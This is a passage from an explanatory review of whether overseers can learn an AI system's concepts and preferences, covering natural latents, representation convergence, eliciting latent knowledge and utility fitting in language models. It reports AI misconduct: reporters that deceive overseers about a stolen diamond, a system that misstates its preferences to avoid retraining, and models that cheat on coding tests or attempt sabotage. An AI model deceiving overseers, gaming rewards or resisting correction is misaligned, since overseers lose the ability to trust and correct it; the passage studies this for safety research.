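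The guarantee also runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice is the overseer and Bob is the system, and Bob's latent variable consists of a coin's bias and the result of its 17th toss. The theorem guarantees that Alice can find her concept, the bias, in Bob's model, but not that she can find Bob's concepts in hers. If Bob values heads on the 17th toss, Alice's category "a bias of 0.6" contains two states that Bob values differently, heads with probability 60% and tails with probability 40%, and Alice has no word for the difference between them.

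The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also strong when one of them has a much better world model. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so an overseer could look for parts of the world that both sides predict equally well. In the tidying example, the inside of the cupboard this evening and next week might work. If nobody moves the things in between, either view shows whether the system stored them, but not whether there is a scratch on the back of a photograph.

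Finally, a translation can exist and still be useless. The theorem limits how uncertain Alice's concept is given Bob's, but not how long or complicated the rule connecting them may be. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. *The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly posts about this research, lists other gaps. Natural latents indicate what information a model has to carry, but give much less information about how the model will represent it. They may also indicate which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the law relating a gas's pressure to its temperature, without giving the law itself. One commenter on the post thinks the theory generalises from too few examples and lumps together things that should be treated separately, such as a particular tree and the class of trees.

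### The dispute over alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, wrote in 2022 that an AI system does not think in the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a post from June 2024, Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this belief. If it were true, he wrote, people could not give such a system faithful instructions, because their words would have no accurate translation in its model. Wentworth put the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%.

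Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the passage from 2022. He expects some match in concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find that a system has distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less of a match in concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the least in concepts that depend on the system's own internals. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand". Nothing in the environment is easy or hard in itself. People judge this by effort, and a system without anything like effort might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. Yudkowsky thinks that human values depend heavily on human internals in this way. Another participant illustrated this with people's concern for emotional states such as happiness and pain, and their desire for some control over their own futures.

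It is not always obvious which concepts depend on the person who uses them. "Apple", "gluon" and "marriage" were the discussion's examples of concepts that do not, but someone objected to "marriage". After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that two people were never married, while a neighbour would say that they had been.

Yudkowsky's argument has a good reply, at least for systems that deal with people. A system that has to predict what people will do or write needs to represent what they want, wherever those wants come from. This applies even to ideals that people fail to live up to, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps someone predict the mistakes students will make. The commenter who made this argument also saw little reason for the system's own values to resemble the human values it represents.

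Wentworth illustrated how alien a model could be with the extreme case of a system that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields. Its simulation would contain people, and it could predict their behaviour perfectly, but it would reason without concepts such as "person" or "company". When another participant objected that such a system could surely answer questions in human terms, Wentworth replied that it could do so without using human concepts. It could simulate the effect of each possible sound from its loudspeaker and emit whichever one achieved its goal.

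A further exchange concerned why this would matter if the answers were right. While a person is present, the system can predict whether that person would approve of a plan. When nobody is there, "what a person would approve of" has to refer to something in the system's own model, possibly a stand-in that matched real approval only in the cases that came up in training. The quantum system is far beyond any possible computer, and Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate. But the example illustrates the difference between being able to answer in human terms and having preferences defined in those terms, which are easy to confuse.

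*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* divides concepts differently, separating perceptual concepts from theoretical ones. It predicts that systems will end up with much the same concepts as people for things we perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than by the features people use. It predicts that theoretical concepts will differ. We have replaced the ancient Greeks' physics but not their concept of a dog, and a system that outgrew human science would probably replace our physics too. Yudkowsky's electrons are therefore a safe example of a shared concept only up to some level of ability. The essay also predicts unfamiliar concepts wherever a system invents them for a purpose, as people did with the pawn in chess, which nobody would think of by studying pieces of wood. This fits Yudkowsky's doubts about concepts tied to action, and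 it makes an overseer's task harder because a system's preferences are likely to involve concepts that it formed in order to act.

### Whether networks converge on the same representations

The dispute is partly empirical. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and tends to give similar lists to inputs that it treats alike. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one learned from images and another from text, because all of them are converging on the same statistical model of reality.

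In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test with a correction for chance. They used 1,024 images with matching texts to compare 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model. For each pair, they measured the similarity between every layer of one model and every layer of the other and kept the highest score, as Huh and colleagues had done.

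Two things can raise such scores when there is no real similarity. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, and when the lists are long compared with the number of samples, some common measures give a high score even to unrelated data. Larger networks also have more layers. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers give 2,304, so the highest score will tend to be higher by luck alone. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole calculation many times. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

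(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s is below τ. With a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only about 0.17.

The result depended on the type of measure. Global measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs, including the distances between them, while local measures compare only which inputs are neighbours. The main local measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. The table shows how closely each type of score correlated with the language model's capability, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

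| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Whole arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Whole arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Ten nearest items | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

So more capable networks agree more about which things are close to one another. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity after the correction, so the networks don't agree on how close those things are. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern for video and text, although agreement on neighbours grew clearly only with the larger video models.

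*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that comparisons of this kind switch both from the whole set to near neighbours and from distances to relations, so a difference in the results could come from either change. The lack of agreement on short distances suggests that the switch to relations matters, because short distances are as local as the lists of neighbours.

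Agreement on neighbours gives an overseer much stronger evidence about broad categories than about fine states. Two networks can both place pictures of tidied rooms together and still disagree about how different any two of those rooms are. The test's thousand or so varied pictures will also include few that differ only in a detail the overseer's records leave out. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) makes the related point that the original findings hold across groups of inputs and do not show whether networks agree about a particular input.

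*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that the agreement was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer. It compares this to mammals, whose early visual systems are alike although the parts of the brain that plan and decide differ greatly between species. Agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, with a CKA similarity score of 0.864 against 0.612, and the study concludes that training makes representations less alike. But CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found can be high by chance, so it is hard to know how much of either score reflects real similarity. If the general pattern is right, it makes inferring preferences harder, because preferences have more to do with how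 a system decides than with how it processes input.

Most of this work uses still images and text. World models also predict the results of actions, and according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly begun to ask whether networks converge on those predictions. The work also compares networks with each other. These networks learned from pictures people took and sentences people wrote, and earlier researchers gave shared training data as one cause of the convergence. Agreement between the networks may therefore reflect the people who made the data as well as the world itself. That would help the overseer of a language model just as much, but it wouldn't help with a system that learned mostly from its own experience.

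### Human categories and the differences within them

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with people. They digitised the results of three psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged how good various items were as examples of a category. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, including furniture, fruit and clothing. The researchers then took the internal representations of these words from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

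They first tested whether the models group items as people do. They had an algorithm sort the representations into as many clusters as there were human categories, without giving it the categories. They then scored the overlap between clusters and categories on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match). Every model scored above chance. The average was about 0.45 for representations of words on their own, and about 0.55 at the best layer once the models had processed the words in a sentence. Model size made little difference, and BERT-large, an old model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. In one model they tracked through training, most of the agreement appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps.

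The models did much worse on differences within a category. For each item, Shani and colleagues measured how close its representation was to that of the category's name, for example "robin" to "bird". They then compared the resulting order of the items with the order from people's ratings. A correlation of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Most models scored below 0.2. The best results were around 0.4 and came from older or smaller models built to represent text or images, not to generate text.

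An invented example shows how weak a correlation of 0.2 is. Suppose people rank five birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken, penguin. A model that ranks them as sparrow, eagle, penguin, robin, chicken has a correlation of 0.2 with that order, even though it places the penguin above the robin.

The layers that separated the categories best were worse than the input layer at ordering the items within them. This pattern would trouble an overseer most, because the system would match the overseer on what counts as "tidied" but not on which cases are central and which are marginal.

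There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The study measured distances between representations rather than asking the models questions. A model could answer correctly that robins are more typical birds than penguins even if its representation of "robin" is no closer to "bird" than its representation of "penguin" is. The study also needed access to the models' internals, which ruled out the leading commercial systems. And a low correlation doesn't mean that a model fails to distinguish robins from penguins. Each word has its own representation, so the model may well have all the distinctions that people have, and more, but arrange them differently.

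Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress information aggressively while people keep richer and less efficient categories. They score each way of grouping the items by how much information it takes to specify the groups plus how widely items spread out within them, and the models' clusters score better than the human categories. However, the clustering algorithm minimises that same spread in the model's own space, so the human categories were very unlikely to score better. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how people and models differ. The findings on boundaries and typicality do not depend on this comparison.

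### Training systems to use human concepts

If a system's concepts differ from people's, its developers can try to change them. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for vision models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. People organise knowledge in levels, from "pet dog" up to "animal". Machine-learning systems often fail to capture these levels, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*. They have particular trouble with things that belong together but look different. Google DeepMind (2025), whose researchers took part in the study, illustrates the problem with "odd one out" judgements, in which someone picks the image that doesn't belong from a set.

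The researchers first trained a "teacher" model to imitate human judgements of similarity. Their method, AligNet, then builds the structure of those judgements into other vision models. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI "thinks" like us* describes it as the first to integrate human semantic structures into such models. Google DeepMind reports that the method made the models more robust and better at generalising. This is some evidence for natural concepts, because it suggests that the way people group things is useful for tasks other than agreeing with people.

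The vision models missed the broad relations between concepts. This is almost the reverse of what Shani and colleagues found in language models, which matched people's broad categories but missed the order within them. The difference is probably because pixels, unlike words, don't already carry those categories. Whether a system shares a concept may therefore depend on what it learned from as much as on how capable it is.

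Like any other feedback, these similarity judgements can convey only the distinctions that people make. A household system could learn from them that storing resembles other ways of looking after things, but it would keep any further distinctions it had found useful.

*Constituting What Counts* doubts that learning the right concepts is the proper aim. It argues that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own position, and proposes an interface between the two. People would decide which lasting things there are, and the machine would infer the events that involve them. In the tidying example, the owners might list "the family photographs", and the system would report that the photographs had gone into the bin. The paper gives people this role because the system should answer to them, not because machines are incapable of identifying objects. Such an interface would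 help an overseer find out what happened to the things on the list, but not whether the system cares about something that nobody listed.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

An overseer could also learn the system's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, which mastered chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero is a good test case because it could not have learned its concepts from human games or commentary, and because chess concepts are the specialised kind that a system might invent for its own purposes.

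Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal representations for directions that correspond to concepts. The more strongly a concept applies to a position, the further the position's representation should lie along that concept's direction. There are too many possible directions to try them all, so they used convex optimisation, a class of methods for problems where any locally best solution is also the best overall. They then successfully taught the concepts to chess grandmasters.

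This shows that people can learn some concepts that no person supplied. For an overseer with coarse categories, that is the most hopeful result in this area, because the categories need not stay coarse. But it does not show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable. Schut and colleagues searched for concepts that were both new and teachable. Concepts that people can't learn would not have reached the grandmasters, so we can't tell from the study how many of those there are. The grandmasters were also among the strongest chess players in the world, and most overseers will know less about a system's field than a grandmaster knows about chess.

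AlphaZero also has a known goal, winning, so a chess player can judge a proposed concept by whether it leads to good moves. An overseer who doesn't know what a system prefers can't check concepts this way. A direction inside the household system might represent how full the cupboard is, how satisfied the owners are, or something else that was correlated with both in training.

### What shared concepts contribute to finding preferences

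These studies measure whether two systems treat the same things as similar, whether a concept helps with prediction, or whether people can learn it. None of them measures a preference, so two household systems with identical world models would match perfectly on every test even if they had opposite values. Similarity is not even a rough guide to value. A network might reasonably represent storing things and throwing them away as similar, because both leave a bare floor, but their owner may value the two very differently.

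Shared concepts do provide a vocabulary. If the system, like the overseer, distinguishes "stored" from "thrown away", the overseer can use the system's choices to assign values to those labels, or offer it bets on which will happen.

The overseer can still misread the system's preferences when the two agree on what a concept covers but the system draws finer distinctions within it. Suppose they agree about what counts as "stored", but the system values dry storage at 14 and damp storage at −26. In both of the original houses, a tenth of storage is damp. The average value of storing is then 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × (−26) = 10, so the overseer solves the equations and gets 10 and 2 as before.

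Now the system moves to a house where half of all storage is damp, and storing makes up 80% of tidying. The overseer predicts that the system will value tidying at 8.4 and tidy the room. But the system values storing there at 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (−26) = −6, and tidying at 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 2 = −4.4, so it leaves the room alone. The overseer applied the word to the right cases but was still wrong about the system's preferences, because the average value of those cases had changed.

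Tests like those of Shani and colleagues could show the overseer that the system organises the inside of a category differently, but not which difference it cares about. Observing more choices in more houses would eventually expose the problem, but only if some houses were damp. It would be quicker to ask the system what distinctions it makes among stored things and which of those distinctions it cares about. A system that shares the overseer's words can answer, but the overseer then has to decide whether to believe it.

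## Whether feedback can secure honest answers about what overseers cannot see

An overseer who wants to know whether stored things are damp can ask the household system, check some of its answers by opening the cupboard, and reward it when it is right. The overseer hopes that a system trained this way will stay honest when nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) looks for a training method that would guarantee this. "Latent" knowledge is what a system knows about things that the people asking can't observe.

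### Two reporters that earn the same reward

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices, and people watch the room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The system then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. The sequences are often too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, and the footage would look equally good.

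The category "the diamond looks safe" therefore covers at least two fine states. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense represent which one it is predicting, because it could hardly predict footage from a tampered camera without accounting for the tampering. So they add a second output to the network, a "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

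Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred into people's terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, and people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the description that fits them. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

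Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they earn the same reward. They disagree once the system finds a plan that makes a missing diamond appear safe on camera. The translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people mislabel any of the training scenes, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

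### Attempts to tell the reporters apart in training

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it would fail. They reject a method if they find a single plausible failure, however rare. They set this standard because a method that works on today's systems could stop working soon after systems outsmart people, leaving little time to find another.

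One way to improve the training data is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, who checks all hundred, still answers correctly throughout training, and it will miss any weakness that depends on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but the reporter could still miss weaknesses that depend on what they haven't learned. Avoiding this would require people to learn everything the predictor knows with about the same amount of computation.

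The other approach is to penalise features that a simulator is likely to have.

| What the training penalises | Why a simulator might have it | How the penalty could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It contains a model of everything a person believes | Translation becomes more complex as the predictor's model grows |
| Long computation | It has to reason through the person's whole model for each question | The reasoning needed in training may be easy |
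| Use of the predictor's final results | It has to wait for the footage | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the diamond will go |
| Inconsistent answers about similar scenes | It reports tampering only where a person would notice | A more elaborate simulator could keep its stories consistent |

The failure in the first row is especially relevant to a system with a fine world model. A simulator needs only the person's model, which stays the same size however detailed the system's model becomes, while a translator has to map the system's model onto the person's. To count the people in a room, it might have to identify atoms from fields, molecules from atoms, and bodies from molecules. The argument that honesty is simpler to learn therefore gets weaker as the system's world model gets finer.

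The Alignment Research Center, which published the work, later offered prizes for better proposals. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of those people. It also published more approaches, with one or two counterexamples to each.

### Honest answers, true answers and learnable mistakes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the worry about simulators as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the system's environment as a causal diagram, whose arrows show which variables influence which others, and each question is about the value of one variable.

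An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. In symbols, the answer y to a question about variable Y is honest if

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible value y′,

where o is what the system observes and P is the probability according to its own world model. A football referee who trusts a linesman will make an honest but untruthful call when the linesman is wrong. So will a referee who overrules a correct linesman in the false belief that someone has bribed him.

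Honest answers and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system whose observations settle the question. Friedl and colleagues derive this from Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent which does well under enough changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to get honest ones.

The difficulty is that other goals can earn the same reward. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some new situation every optimal policy for the second does very badly on the first. According to the paper's Lemma 1, if a training method may output any agent that is optimal in training, it may output one that pursues the second objective. This is because an agent that pursues the second objective everywhere is also optimal for the first in training.

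To apply this to honesty, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator that rewards the answers it believes. An *evaluation simulator* is a system that gives the answer its evaluator would believe, whether or not the system itself believes it. The human simulator is the case where the evaluator is human.

Suppose the household system reports what happened to the contents of a room, and the overseer checks the report by looking in the bin that evening. On Fridays the collectors empty the bin at noon. When the system throws things away on a Friday morning, the overseer finds an empty bin, concludes the things are in the cupboard, and marks "thrown away" as wrong. The system therefore gets more reward by answering "stored" on Fridays. This mistake is *learnable*, meaning that the system's best guess about the overseer's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if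 the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that is optimal in training is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

Random mistakes do less harm. If the collectors came early on one day in twenty, and the system couldn't tell which days, "thrown away" would still earn the reward 95% of the time, so the system would do best by answering honestly.

Suppose the developers notice the problem and leave Fridays out of training. The overseer then never makes a mistake in training, but "give true answers" and "give answers the overseer will believe" have the same optimal policies there, so Lemma 1 applies. By Theorem 5.2, a method that is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training may produce the evaluation simulator if the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. The simulator would throw the things away on its first Friday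 in use and report that it had stored them.

### What "indifferent" means

Theorem 5.2 relies mainly on the condition of indifference. A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The theorem therefore shows that perfect feedback can't by itself rule out dishonesty, not that dishonesty is likely. This is still useful to know because developers might otherwise expect careful enough labelling to solve the problem.

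The theorem doesn't apply to a method that reliably leads to honest agents for some other reason. Ordinary neural network training favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, so it probably isn't indifferent between translators and simulators. But developers who want to rely on this would have to know that it favours translators. The penalties in the table were attempts to make it do so.

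Economists have ways to reward honesty, but Friedl and colleagues explain why these don't solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. The bets on storage described earlier also require someone to look in the cupboard and pay out. An overseer who wants to simply ask needs a system that stays honest even when nothing depends on its answer.

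### When the system has more variables than its overseer

Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI system and its developers share one set of variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. They acknowledge that this assumption leaves out ontology mismatch, although ARC describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Dropping the assumption in stages shows what changes.

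If each of the overseer's categories is a group of the system's fine states, honesty can still be defined, but the honest answer depends on how the question groups those states. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.4 to "left", 0.35 to "stored" and 0.25 to "thrown away". If the overseer asks whether the room was tidied or left, the honest answer is "tidied", because "stored" and "thrown away" have a combined probability of 0.6. If the overseer offers all three options, the honest answer is "left", because it is the most probable. An overseer who heard only the second answer would wrongly conclude that the room probably wasn't tidied.

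An honest answer can also omit what matters. The honest answer to "Was the room tidied?" is "yes" whether the photographs are in the cupboard or the bin. Christiano and colleagues accept this limit and aim for "narrow" elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to people and have a clear answer. They think this may be enough for safety, because people mostly need to know whether things look fine for the usual reasons.

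In one example, a system represents the world as constantly changing fields, so no single object in its model corresponds to a chair. At 7:05 someone swaps the chair in a room for an identical one. It would plainly be false to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even though philosophers can argue about what makes a chair the same chair. The system can answer correctly without sharing the concept of a chair, as long as it can translate the question about causes.

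Other words translate less well. Suppose people think a bad air called miasma causes flu, and the system's model contains viruses instead. If ten guests catch flu at a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to say there was miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should say there was none, even though people might suspect miasma in both cases. But the researchers wouldn't count a wrong answer as a clear failure, because "miasma" isn't precise enough to settle which answer is right. Friedl and colleagues go further and ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's world model.

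### From questions about facts to questions about preferences

Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the diamond partly because the answers are objective facts about the outside world, unlike claims about what a system is "trying" to do. An overseer who asks the household system whether it prefers storing or throwing away must distinguish between the same two reporters, with fewer ways to do so.

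One problem is that the overseer can't look up the system's utility function to check its answers, the way it can open a cupboard to check what is inside. The nearest substitute is to ask the system which method it would choose, let it choose, and reward it if its choice matches its answer. This covers only choices that the overseer can stage. It also lets the system pass by changing its choice instead of telling the truth. Suppose a system values storing things at 2 and throwing them away at 10, and the overseer retrains any system that admits to preferring throwing away. If avoiding retraining is worth more than 8 to the system, it does best to answer "storing" and then store things for as long as the test lasts.

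The result that honesty and truth coincide doesn't extend to preferences either. It relies on capable agents having to learn a model of their environment, but the model they must learn doesn't include their own utility function. A system may act on a preference without representing it as something it could report. As with the question about miasma, nothing in the system's world model would then answer the overseer's question.

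A simulator does not have this problem. An overseer who rewarded storing throughout training will expect the system to prefer storing, so the simulator answers "storing". An honest system that does prefer storing gives the same answer. Lemma 1 still applies because it holds for any two objectives with the same optimal policies in training.

Honesty about facts would nevertheless help an overseer find preferences. The keeper and the discarder from the earlier example make the same choices because the discarder has both the shares and the values backwards. If the overseer asks each of them what will happen when someone tidies the house with plenty of cupboard space, an honest keeper answers "stored" and an honest discarder answers "thrown away". If they also give honest probabilities, the overseer learns what shares each of them believes in and can solve the equations for the two houses to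 find each one's values. The overseer doesn't have to ask about preferences, but does have to know how the system turns its values into choices. The overseer also has to think of the right question, and nobody will ask about damp storage without suspecting that damp matters.

Overseers may also not need to look for the system's preferences at all. In the vault example, people choose between plans, and honest answers about each plan's results would let them choose well. Christiano and colleagues sketch how to extend this to distant consequences that nobody can yet judge. People would use factual answers to decide which of their possible selves tomorrow they would most trust, those selves would do the same for the next day, and the last in the chain would evaluate the plan. This would give a system a goal to pursue, but it wouldn't help someone who has already trained a system and doesn't know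 what goal it has.

### Correcting feedback for what the evaluator believes

Theorem 5.1 assumes that the training rewards whatever the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré propose to work out what the evaluator believed and interpret the feedback accordingly. In their model, introduced earlier, a rating adds up the values of the features that the evaluator believes are present:

rating = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature).

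If developers know the believed strengths, they can solve for the values. In an invented example, a child called Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Subtracting twice the second row from the fourth leaves only the non-linear plot, which must be worth 4 − 2 = 2. Moral lessons are then worth −1, scariness 1 and rule-breaking −2. With these values, developers can predict how much Alice would like a story she has never seen.

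Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the evaluator's values for every possible course of events if the features of each course of events are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believed were present in the rated examples. This is the same rank condition as in the example of the two houses, with believed features in place of shares. Prior knowledge can make up for missing ratings. For example, if we know that Alice's values for scariness and moral lessons are opposites, she doesn't need to rate the third story.

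An evaluator's limited view may or may not leave their preferences ambiguous. Suppose someone rates four pieces of computer code and overlooks a security vulnerability in one of them. None of the ratings depends on how they feel about vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true one. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability they notice removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first vulnerability. But developers can work out whether the feedback is ambiguous only if they know what the evaluator noticed and missed.

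Lang and Forré acknowledge that exact knowledge of this kind is unrealistic, but prove that developers can instead use a different, finer set of features if a linear map translates it into the evaluator's features and beliefs. The finer set may need more ratings to remove the ambiguity. They suggest taking the features from inside a large AI model. The most speculative part, they say, is getting this model to miss what the evaluator would miss, perhaps by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator.

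This method recovers the evaluator's values, not the system's. Applying it to the system would require knowing what the system believes, and choices alone don't provide that information.

### How narrow feedback generalises in language models

Whether training favors some of the goals that fit its data over others is partly an empirical question, and experiments with language models have begun to answer it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security vulnerabilities but didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers. They called the effect "emergent misalignment".

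The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. So the effect of training on a behaviour depended on the reason the surrounding text implied for it. The original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", and training on them moved the model partly towards the broader aim.

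Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect later in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and in some models up to 40% of answers were misaligned.

Two papers from October 2025, by Daniel Tan and colleagues and by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, used this sensitivity to context to control what a model learns. Their method, "inoculation prompting", adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removes it after training. In Tan and colleagues' simplest case, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was to always speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The same method greatly reduced emergent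 misalignment from training on insecure code. Wichers and colleagues trained models on programs that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, with an instruction to write such programs. Once the instruction was removed, these models cheated less than models trained without it, and they had still learned to code.

A November 2025 study from Anthropic extended the result to reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, this wider misalignment fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

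These results give some hope of avoiding the impossibility theorem, because they show that when several lessons fit the behaviour developers reward, developers can influence which one a model learns without changing that behaviour. But none of the experiments tested whether a model reported its beliefs or simulated an evaluator. Inoculation also requires developers to name the trait they don't want, so it offers little help with a preference that depends on a distinction they have never noticed.

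The Anthropic study also found that ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the misaligned model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. An overseer who asked this model about its preferences in a chat could have received a reassuring answer that didn't predict how it behaved as an agent.

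## Whether language models have one ranking to recover

The methods for working out a system's preferences assume that it has one utility function, which stays the same across situations and questions. The household system had one because the example stipulated it. Researchers disagree about whether language models do. Some find that large models rank outcomes consistently enough for a utility function to describe the ranking. Others reply that such a function is easy to fit and proves little, or that a language model can play many characters and has no single ranking of its own.

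### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, so the result for each pair is the percentage of answers that favoured each outcome.

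They then looked for numbers that would explain the percentages. Their formula treats the value of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones. If the fitted values also predict choices that the program hasn't seen, the model's answers follow something like a single ranking.

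The fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by Mazeika and colleagues using scores on a multiple-choice exam. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer. A model that chose uniformly at random from each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles. The rate was below 1% for the largest models.

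Another of their tests used coarse descriptions that give no probabilities. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" covers a separate outcome for each possible candidate. If a model follows the averaging formula, its value for this description should equal the weighted average of its values for those outcomes. The two were roughly equal, and across a set of such cases, the gap was smaller in more capable models. The gap also shrank with capability for lotteries that stated their probabilities. This is some of the best evidence that a language model's preferences among coarse descriptions depend on its preferences among finer ones.

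The fitted values can also conflict with a model's statements about itself. GPT-4o's values implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

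The method gives similar results on a narrower subject. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had GPT-5.1 compare 144 teaching scenarios. For each of 48 principles, one scenario followed the principle, one was neutral and one went against it. Only 0.22% of sampled triples contained a cycle, and the fitted values predicted 92.79% of the model's choices. But two thirds of the possible pairs contain scenarios of different kinds, and a model that only sorted the scenarios into good, neutral and bad would answer all of those consistently.

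### Why a good fit may be weak evidence

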